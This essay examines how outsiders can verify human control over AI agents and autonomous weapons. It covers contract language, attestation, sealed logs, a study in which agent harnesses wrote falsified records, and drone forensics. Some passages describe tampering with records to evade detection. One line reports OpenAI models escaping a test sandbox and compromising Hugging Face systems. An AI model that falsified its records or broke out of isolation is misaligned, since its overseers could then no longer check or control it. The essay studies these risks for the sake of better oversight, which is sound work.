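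Few people outside the two parties could fill in the right-hand column. Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general have the authority to ask, but OpenAI's post names no outside body with access. The public did not get the contract either. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that when an X user pressed Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, for the contract's wording, she replied that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

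The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, then sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2026 it published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It reported that the amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", and that the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

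Another document in the release described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had agreed to that, the refusals in its safety stack would provide less protection than readers of its February post probably assumed. OpenAI says the text was a Pentagon draft that it rejected. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer first confirmed it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and days later called it a non-final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date. In the February amendment, the government blacked out the text under the same heading. OpenAI's account may well be right, but an outsider with a court case, the documents and a lawyer's confirmation still could not establish how the contract required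 OpenAI to configure the model.

### A prohibition with a condition

The red line on weapons is unconditional, but the contract language that OpenAI published is not. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". The rule that the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it doesn't prohibit such use when none of the three requires human control.

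Such cases may be common. Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of human judgment, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that department policy never requires human control of an autonomous weapon. OpenAI could reply that the directive's requirements amount to control in the ordinary sense. The published excerpt defines neither term. The word "independently" is also open to interpretation, since a model that picks targets for another program to assign to drones is arguably not directing anything independently.

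A second dispute is about whether later changes in the law affect what the contract allows. OpenAI states that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the military's use must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Mulligan said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract's published wording does not achieve this.

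Howard and Versweyveld base part of their argument on the excerpt's wording. "Consistent with applicable law" repeats "lawful purposes", and the condition in the weapons sentence removes the limit that the sentence sets. The excerpt also has no "freezing clause", which parties can write if they want to fix the law at the date of signing. It does cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive that creates no new duty.

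The rest of the argument comes from court decisions. In 1871 a railroad gave an injured couple, the Mottleys, free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railroad honour the Mottleys' passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes". The Court read this to include later laws, and held that a contract does not take away the government's power to legislate, although the government may owe damages.

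These cases support the conclusion less well than the close reading does. The Mottleys lost because a later law prohibited what the railroad had promised. A later, looser directive could threaten OpenAI's red line, but it would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to keep a stricter promise. Buyers often agree not to do things that the law allows. So the contract could have held the Pentagon to the 2023 standard, and the issue is whether its words do. Howard and Versweyveld have the better case on that question, unless an unpublished part of the contract says otherwise. The date is the best evidence for OpenAI's reading, but the company attached it to testing, not to human control.

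Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the department can change its own policies at any time. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive three months later.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced new terms under which the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reproduced the text, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited Axios's sources as saying that the parties had not yet formally signed it as of 3 March. The announced changes do not alter the weapons clause. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept, without mentioning the condition, that the signed agreement rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

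### Whether an autonomous weapon needs a model on board

If the contract is weak, assurance of human control has to come more from the system's architecture. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", so a cloud-only agreement cannot power them. This is a better commitment than a promise about intentions because an inspector could in principle check whether OpenAI's models run on any drone. But it protects human control only if fully autonomous weapons do require edge deployment.

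A system's design can provide some evidence that humans stay in control. Most military drones need a constant link to an operator, and jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. A drone that must find its own target after losing the link needs the software on board, so it can't rely on a large language model on a distant server. On-board autonomy is also still limited. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asserts that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. The paper later describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems", however, so its threshold for full autonomy is not entirely consistent.

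But the premise covers only one way to build an autonomous weapon. The definition in Directive 3000.09 depends on the operator's role and does not mention where the computer is. Suppose a model in a data centre compares satellite images, chooses a building and sends its coordinates to a missile battery, which fires automatically without anyone approving the target. The missile needs the coordinates only once, before launch, so the model can stay in the cloud.

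CSIS makes a more general version of this argument. It holds that the *kill chain*, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, now runs through software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and can determine when and what to strike. It wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets unaided once activated. If the definition excludes the program that chooses the target, a developer can truthfully say that its model is not in any weapon. CSIS also predicts that such software will "soon" work without an operator in the loop, and it favours building the software quickly, but its argument about definitions doesn't depend on either view.

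OpenAI's models now seem to run within software that people use for targeting. Maven Smart System is the American military's main software for combining battlefield data, and CSIS writes that its makers built it for intelligence and targeting. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that troops on Maven had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not say what the models do there, and Maven has many other uses. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

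None of this is evidence that Maven attacks anything without human approval, but a "cloud-only" design does not prove that it cannot. That depends on the connection between Maven's output and the units that fire, which OpenAI does not run and has not described.

### Matching the disclosure to the running system

Even when a disclosure is complete, the system in use may differ from it. A technique called *remote attestation* partly addresses this problem by having a computer's hardware produce a signed report of the software it is running.

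1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on. The chip keeps these hashes in a form that later software can add to but cannot rewrite.
3. A checker elsewhere sends the machine a random number, so that its operator cannot reply with an old report.
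4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the random number.
5. The checker uses the maker's certificate to verify the signature, then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

The list in the last step depends on the disclosure, because a hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Someone has to read the source code, confirm that the program holds every strike order until an operator approves it, then compile the code and get the same hash. After that, a matching report is good evidence that the machine loaded the reviewed program.

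A designer can strengthen the link. Suppose a drone releases a weapon only on an order signed with a particular key, and the command server's chip unlocks that key only for the approved software. A commander who installed a version without the human approval step could still run it, but the drone would reject its orders. The same arrangement would work for a mail gateway or the service that sends instructions to a driverless taxi.

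Attestation could also reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking. OpenAI could publish the hashes of its military safety software, and a cleared inspector could confirm that the hashes from the deployed machines match, without either releasing the code. OpenAI's account of the agreement does not mention attestation. Its promise to keep updating the classifiers would make attestation harder, because each update changes the hash and someone would have to review the new version. A classifier is also harder to review than an approval step. An engineer can read a rule that blocks unapproved orders, but a classifier's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read that way, so the inspector would have to test it.

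Attestation also has firmer limits. The report covers what the machine loaded, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the approved program may leave the hashes unchanged. Settings that the program reads later, such as a list of users who may skip approval, are missing from the report unless the designer included them. The checker must also trust the chip maker. Researchers with physical access to supposedly protected chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and an army has physical access to its own drones and servers. Most importantly, a report describes only the machine that produced it, so Zhao's coverage condition applies to machines as it does to emails. If a second server can also send strike orders, a perfect report from the first is no evidence about the second.

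Within those limits, design evidence can sometimes prove what happened. If drones could release weapons only through software that blocked unapproved orders, and that software ran unchanged all month, then no drone released a weapon without approval that month. Few real systems are that strict, because armies want an override for emergencies and companies want one for maintenance. Once an override exists, the configuration shows that somebody could have used it, but not whether anybody did.

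## Logs and who writes them

A log might show whether anyone used an override, if it recorded each use and nobody has altered the entries since. Cryptography is good at exposing alterations, but whether the original entries were true and complete depends on who wrote them.

### Sealing a log

Suppose an agent's own software writes a log with three entries:

1. 10:00. The agent asks to email report.pdf to a client.
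2. 10:02. A user, Lee, approves.
3. 10:03. The agent sends report.pdf.

To build a hash chain, the software hashes the first entry, giving h₁ = H(e₁). It then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so h₂ = H(e₂, h₁) and h₃ = H(e₃, h₂). If someone changes "Lee" to "Chen" in entry 2, the entry no longer matches h₂. That person can recompute h₂, but doing so changes h₃. Anyone who kept a copy of the original h₃ can detect a change anywhere in the log. Without that copy, the chain gives little protection, because someone who controls the whole file can recompute every hash.

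To make edits harder to hide, the software signs h₃ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who lacks the private key cannot sign the edited chain, but the developer can because it holds the key.

An outside checkpoint exposes later edits by the developer. At 10:04 the software sends h₃ to another party, such as a public timestamping service, which certifies the value and the time without having to read the log. If the developer edits entry 2 a week later, the new h₃ will not match the certified one. The protection starts only when the hash is sent, so a firm that sends one hash a day has up to a day to rewrite its entries.

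Suppose that at 10:02 the agent also emailed payroll.xlsx without asking, and the software did not log it. Or suppose Lee never approved anything and the software wrote entry 2 anyway. The chain, the signature and the checkpoint would pass in both cases, because the software computed them over whatever it wrote. This illustrates the earlier proof that integrity does not guarantee completeness. Even *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which proposes signed records for coding agents on behalf of the software company JFrog, acknowledges this limit and adds that signing does not stop anyone from deleting the record.

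### What happened when researchers falsified sealed records

In *Hearsay*, Jiahong Dai and colleagues in Singapore and the United States tested all this on working software. They studied the *harness*, the program that drives an AI agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record of the run.

They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the logs. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software, and the other three keep an append-only log that the software writes itself. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no independent record in any of them. The human spot checks covered other properties, so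 this result relies on the models' reading of the code, although anyone can look up the quoted lines. The sample doesn't include Claude Code because the audit needed public source code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and modified the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check.

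Logs can also have gaps that nobody created deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. In 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had sent, and the harness had rejected nearly all of those 37. Rejected calls never ran, so their absence would not falsify a claim that a person approved every action, but it would matter a great deal to a claim about what the agent had attempted.

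Most records were better than this. Of the 365 records the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was misleading.

### Why a careful reader is not enough

*Hearsay* tested whether an experienced auditor or a capable model would notice that a record had been altered. The researchers collected records from five harnesses running fourteen programming tasks, copied 115 of them, and removed, changed or invented one passage in each copy. They repaired the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not reliably pick out the copy. Readers then saw one record at a time.

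Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance, flagging 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones. Three human volunteers read each record and, by majority vote, they flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

In 74 to 91 per cent of runs, the same models correctly identified the software fault that the agent had been working on. But when the researchers traced each quoted passage to its writer, the share with support beyond the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points lower than the models had claimed. An auditor could therefore report correctly what went wrong, and cite the log throughout, but have verified very little of it.

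Newer models will probably detect more of the invented passages, but the same-records lemma implies that no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace.

### Comparing two records

What does work is a second record. The researchers put a ledger outside the harness. It logs every request to the model and every reply, along with every process that starts and every file that changes. A short program then compares the ledger with the harness's record:

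1. Split both into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the instructions for one tool call, or the output of one tool.
2. Look for each ledger unit in the record. A unit that appears only in the ledger is an omission.
3. Look for each record unit in the ledger. A unit that appears only in the record is a fabrication, or a genuine entry that someone rewrote.
4. Discard differences on a fixed list of exemptions, such as notices that the harness legitimately adds itself.

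In the email example, a mail gateway's ledger would list payroll.xlsx and the agent's log would not, so step 2 would report the discrepancy. If the server that handles approvals had no entry from Lee, step 3 would report the invented approval. Neither step requires anyone to judge whether the log looks plausible.

The exemptions need more care, because a list that is too short produces false alarms, and one written after reading the records can be made to excuse anything in them. The fairest test was therefore on the GPT-5.5 runs, for which the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any records existed.

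| Test | Altered records found | Clean records flagged for text absent from the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |

The DeepSeek records were "held out", meaning that the researchers wrote the rules for splitting records into units without looking at those records. The detection rate is convincing, but the count of only one false alarm is not, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the results. The GPT-5.5 runs remove that doubt. On those runs, the omission check also flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, in every case because SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls.

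Two of the 66 alterations went undetected. One of them changed a test result from "failed" to "passed" in the last output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of it.

The researchers also tried to defeat the method. They gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. After the first 50 records, the researchers wrote a fix that stops a record from using one ledger entry twice, and it caught every attempt on the other 50. The stricter version also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

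A cleverer deception is to feed the model the same falsehood that goes into the record. The researchers modified a harness to report failed tests as passed to both the model and the record, so the false result also appeared in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. However, the other half of the ledger, logged by the operating system, contained the test process's failing exit code. This exposed all 11 false reports, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

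The main limitation of *Hearsay* for verifying human control is that nobody approved anything during the tests, because the consumer products ran with every confirmation answered in advance. A click on "approve" need not pass through the model or start a process, so the study's ledger could miss it. The tasks were also all programming and lasted at most seven minutes each. The study is strong evidence that a second writer can check what an agent did, but checking who approved it requires a separate ledger kept elsewhere.

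### Where a second writer could sit

An AI agent's activity can be logged in at least four places. A proxy can record the traffic between the harness and the model. The operating system can record the programs that run. The services where actions take effect, such as a mail gateway or a bank, can record what reaches them. A separate approval server can record the decisions of signed-in people.

Kainan and Hershman describe an easier way to collect the first kind of data, using hooks, which are events that the harness emits as it runs. But the harness still determines what the other program receives through hooks, whereas a proxy records what passes through it whether or not the harness emits an event.

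All network traffic must also go through the proxy. In the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers confined each run to a network compartment whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. More capable agents may be harder to confine. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models circumvented the isolation of an internal security test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

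The researchers assumed that whoever ran their sandbox, and so controlled the ledger, was honest. A company making a promise about its own agent would normally run the sandbox itself, and could rewrite the ledger to match the log. Model providers may store copies of the calls they receive, which can be used to check the ledger. The provider's copies of all 708 calls in the three-harness runs matched the ledger byte for byte, but the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls for the two harnesses added later.

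Log copies held by a model's provider help to check the claims of a firm that rents the model. When the provider itself makes the claim, records from the customer's mail gateway or approval server are better evidence.

Remote staff can reach a driverless car only through a radio link, and the car's software can move it only by sending commands to the steering, brakes and motor. A sealed recorder connected to both, built by another supplier and readable by the regulator, could show when a message arrived from the remote centre and what the car did next. The mobile network operator could also log when data passed and how much, though encryption would hide the content. Without independent records like these, a firm that writes the driving software and runs the remote centre keeps the records for both.

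### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education and migration. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. National authorities, but not the public, can demand access to the logs.

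None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, the Act will not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and cars will mostly fall under vehicle-approval law instead. An agent that writes software or sends email is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

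The Act also barely addresses who should write the log. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) sorts logging failures under Articles 12 and 19 into five types: missing events, missing fields, overly short retention, manual or sampled logging, and logs that can't be linked to a software version. A log written solely by the developer's own program could avoid all five. The paper's tool for finding these failures uses questionnaires that the companies fill in, so it also depends on the developer's account.

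Article 12 doesn't require the logs of all high-risk systems to identify the people who verified each result. It requires this only of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. Janssen argues that a log can therefore meet the literal requirements of Article 12 without providing evidence of the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970 will be the international standard for AI logging, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, is tied more closely to the Act. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that in June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. According to catalogue entries, the European editions are expected to be published in May and June 2027, about six months before the first of the delayed duties begins.

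CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists human oversight among the events that should trigger logging. It allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system and mentions external observers as possible sources of log entries. Unless the final text is stricter, developers could choose whether to use an independent logger.

### Recorders in automated cars

Vehicle law is further along because regulators have already decided what a car must record. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a person stays ready to take over. It requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, which logs each time the driving system switches on or off, each request for the driver to take over, and each override by the driver, with the time and the reason. An ordinary *event data recorder* instead saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar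 data around a crash.

Logs for driverless cars need different fields. Germany's Road Traffic Act comes close to requiring a log of human approvals. The keeper of such a vehicle, usually the company that operates it, must store the times when remote supervisors approved alternative manoeuvres, along with commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

| Recorder | Can it show whether a person or the software was in charge? | Who can read it |
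|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving storage under UN Regulation 157 | Yes, at each change of control | National law decides. The data must be readable through a standard interface |
| Event data recorder in the EU | Not designed to | Authorities, for accident research and analysis, in anonymised form |
| Event data recorder in the US | Federal rules do not require it | The owner or lessee. Others generally need consent, a court order or another legal ground |
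| Stored data for driverless vehicles in Germany | Yes, including remote approvals | The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data from the keeper |

The carmaker or the operator supplies the equipment that fills these recorders, so none of them is a second writer. They still improve on the logs of AI agents. The law fixes the fields in advance, so a company cannot claim after a crash that it never recorded who was driving. A standard interface also lets an investigator read the data without asking the manufacturer to interpret it, which matters given the disputes over Tesla's crash data.

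Under the access rules, an American owner can use the recorder to contest an account of a single crash, but has no comparable way to check a claim about a whole fleet. The German authority can ask about the fleet, but passengers and journalists have to rely on what it publishes.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Developers have reasonable objections to a second record. An agent's log may contain private emails, medical details or a customer's source code, and keeping a second copy increases the risk of theft. A car's log can reveal where someone lives. The European rule that event data recorders stay anonymous protects drivers but makes the data less useful for holding anyone responsible.

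The second writer often does not need the contents. A mail gateway can keep the hash of each attachment, as in Zhao's example, and the two-way comparison can match hashes instead of text. Both sides would first have to put the text into the same format, since one extra space changes a hash. They would also need to include a secret key in the calculation, or an intruder could guess short messages, hash the guesses and look for matches. Comparing hashes protects privacy in routine checks, but an investigator who finds a mismatch will still want to read the message.

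Trade secrets call for a similar arrangement. They are a good reason to limit who reads the ledger, but a much weaker reason to let only the developer write it. An auditor could run the comparison on the developer's premises and take away only the list of differences. Or an outside custodian could hold the ledger in encrypted form and open it only in a dispute, under conditions agreed beforehand.

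According to the draft logging standard, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. The burden was small for the agents in *Hearsay*. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, largely because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Keeping one copy would have cut that to 1.08 times. The core mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

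These figures come from short programming tasks, and a car's cameras produce far more data than an agent's messages. But a recorder that logs changes of control and remote commands does not have to store video. The custodian is likely to be the larger expense, because it would need staff, security and a legal duty to keep the ledger away from the company being checked.

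## Records that could show who fired a weapon

A custodian of this kind could also hold evidence about weapons. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or the software decided to fire, because the same drone may be able to attack either way. Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) describes a dispute over Kargu-2 drones in Libya, in which Turkey's head of defence industries denied that the drones had hunted soldiers by themselves but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use such technology.

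*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that some weapons might already find, track and rank targets and wait only for a "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Inspectors could read the code to look for the switch, but armies would consider that far too intrusive, and a technician could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

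A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024 and would not give them up soon, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024).

### The glass box proposal

Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They proposed that inspectors stop looking for the switch and instead check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. Their treaty would require a person in the loop for every use of force, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. A new international organisation would do the checking, in these steps:

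1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control console saves what was on the screen, the commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them might carry a physical key without which the weapon will not work.
2. The stretch of data that ends with the order to attack becomes the engagement record. The state keeps it.
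3. A sealed device on the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because anyone can study the design of its hardware and software. They call the hash and the time together a *use-of-force identifier*.
4. The console's box immediately sends the identifier over the normal communications link to a second glass box on the weapon.
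5. The weapon's box logs the time of the shot, a hash of the weapon's own data, and the identifier when it arrives.
6. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy their contents into a database. Anyone who stole the database would learn nothing about tactics, because it would contain only hashes and times.
7. If someone questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for that one record, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, the inspectors can examine what the operator saw and did.

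In Altmann's later version, the organisation would also pick some attacks at random. It would wait until a record had lost its military value, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

The glass box independently records the time of the order, but it only seals the video, which the state's console produces. Under the proposal, the weapon's box can either detect a shot by itself or rely on a signal from the weapon. If it relies on the signal, a state could hide a shot by suppressing that signal.

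### Two attacks compared

Suppose a drone launches a missile at a truck on two different days. The times below are invented.

| Event | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon's box detects the launch | 14:03:22.1 | 14:03:19.8 |
| Console's box logs the operator's order | 14:03:21.4 | 14:03:21.4 |
| Identifier reaches the weapon's box | 14:03:22.5 | 14:03:22.5 |

In the first attack, the order came 0.7 seconds before the launch. If the state later hands over a record with the right hash, and the video shows an operator selecting the truck, the evidence supports the claim that this operator ordered the shot. It falls a little short of proof, since the record would show the same times if the drone had been about to fire anyway.

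In the second attack, the missile left 1.6 seconds before the order, so that order cannot have caused the launch. If the boxes hold no earlier order, they contradict the claim that someone at this console fired the missile, though a person could have fired it from another console outside the scheme. A clock error of two seconds would reverse the finding about this console, so inspectors would have to test the clocks as well as the seals.

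In both attacks the identifier arrived less than three seconds after the launch. This is evidence that the link was working by then, which is weaker than evidence that the drone was waiting for permission to fire. A stricter design would stop the weapon from firing until the identifier arrived. Armies would probably resist this, because a faulty box could then disarm the weapon.

### Jamming, broad approvals, missing boxes and staged records

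Suppose the enemy jams the link just after the order gets through. The drone fires as instructed, but the identifier never reaches it. The two boxes still show an order followed by a shot, so an inspector should not conclude that the drone acted alone. But the state cannot support the claim that the drone was in contact with its operator when it attacked.

Jamming is a bigger problem for record-keeping when the drone is itself the bomb, because the explosion destroys the box on board. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station compute both hashes, but a jammed drone can't send anything. Many drones now use machine vision to follow a target through the last stage of an attack after an operator has chosen it. If the link fails during that stage, the console's record can support the claim that a person chose a target, but it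 can't show whether the drone hit that target.

An operator may also approve an area instead of individual targets, for example by ordering a drone to attack any vehicle within a certain square for the next 20 minutes. The order comes before every shot, the hashes match, and the video shows a real person approving it. These records support the claim that a person authorised the attack but disprove the claim that a person chose each target. If the drone fires six times, the boxes will hold one order and six shots, which would alert inspectors to the area approval before the state disclosed anything.

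Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator facing a single group of possible targets could "just say 'Go'". They proposed a legal standard rather than a device. Wherever there was any ambiguity, the operator would have to select the target with one unmistakable action. Starting the attack would require another. The commander would also need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, which would exclude much of the AI-assisted targeting that armies already use.

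Records can't support a claim about "every" attack if even one weapon lacks a box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but a register doesn't show which weapons a state left off it. Zhao's coverage condition applies here too, and the size of modern drone fleets makes it hard to meet. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann expects the boxes to add negligible cost compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone that flies many missions, but less so for a cheap one that explodes on its first.

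Finally, a state could falsify the record before the box hashes it. It might insert the operator's key, show the camera an actor's hands and let a program send the order. The hash would match, but the claim that a person decided to fire would be false.

Forging the record is harder because the box seals it within moments of the order, so a forger would need convincing footage ready by then. Inspectors could also compare the operator's screen with data from the weapon, but the state runs both machines and could falsify both records. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann lists cheating among the problems that researchers still have to study.

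### Whether limits on autonomous weapons can be verified

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, was more pessimistic. Altmann quotes its conclusion that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". But the commission also recommended looking for technical means to verify future agreements.

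Altmann agrees that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself, but he argues that inspectors can check "with an adequate degree of certainty" whether a person controlled a past attack. His reasons are that armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, that hashing software is widely used, and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

Whether checking afterwards is enough depends on the limit's purpose. It could satisfy a court or parliament that wants to know who ordered a particular strike. But an inspection months later would do little to reassure a general who fears that an enemy will switch thousands of drones to autonomous mode on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann allowed for this in 2013, when they judged their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic military targets" but thought that strategic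 weapons might need stronger ones.

They also expected that powerful autonomous weapons would require development and testing on a scale that would be hard to hide. Cheap hardware has weakened that argument. Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

Altmann's title, *Verification Is Possible*, therefore overstates the evidence. The scheme is coherent, but he was still calling for developers to build the boxes and test them in simulations. On present evidence, the commission was right about what states can verify today, and Altmann argues reasonably that they could verify more if they agreed to keep the records.

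### What wreckage and behaviour can reveal

Kallenborn proposes instead that investigators study how drones behave in combat and examine the ones that crash or get shot down, which does not require the attacker's cooperation. Armies that use drones in huge numbers lose many of them, so investigators have plenty of material. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, as well as parts that specialists can trace to a manufacturer.

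| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | Nobody controlled the drone in flight | A person set a fixed target before launch |
| Software that recognises targets | The drone could have chosen a target | An operator had to confirm each choice |
| No specialised AI chip | The drone could not choose targets | A simple autonomous weapon may not need one |
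| Reactions too fast for a person | Software made the decision | A person approved that response in advance |
| Hundreds of drones attacking together | There were too few operators to control each one | The drones followed preset GPS routes |

Kallenborn regards a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. This is in some tension with his remark that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills. A missing chip is probably better evidence about a drone's autonomy when the drone would have to recognise a camouflaged vehicle than when it could attack anything that moves.

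Like logs, forensic evidence can contradict a promise of human control more easily than support one. Even if investigators recovered a thousand drones with working radio receivers, they could not confirm that people approve every strike, since each drone could have attacked without using its receiver. Investigators may also find nothing useful, because military drones can carry self-destruct devices and encrypted storage. Kallenborn therefore recommends combining wreckage with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and official policy.

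### The killings reported in Ukraine

Two reported attacks in Ukraine show how much the available evidence can vary. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that investigation, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the same report, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

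The Ukrainian investigators examined that drone and others of the same type, called Molniya, and found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six drones had flown together, and none was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, and experts said its code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone picks out an object such as a propane tank.

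If these findings are accurate, they are good evidence that nobody steered the drones by radio. An examiner would also need to look for a spool of fibre-optic cable, because some drones in this war receive commands through a cable and need no antenna. The evidence that software made the final choice is weaker, because code shows only what a drone could recognise. An examiner would need a log from the flight to see what it did recognise, and Meduza mentions none.

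The findings do not support the broader claim that no person chose what to attack, because by the investigators' account somebody chose the petrol station. This is the area-approval case, and whether the weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition. A UN group of government experts provisionally agreed on one in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), under which a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. A lawyer applying the Pentagon's definitions might argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific group that an operator selected.

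It may also be that no human or machine chose the victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

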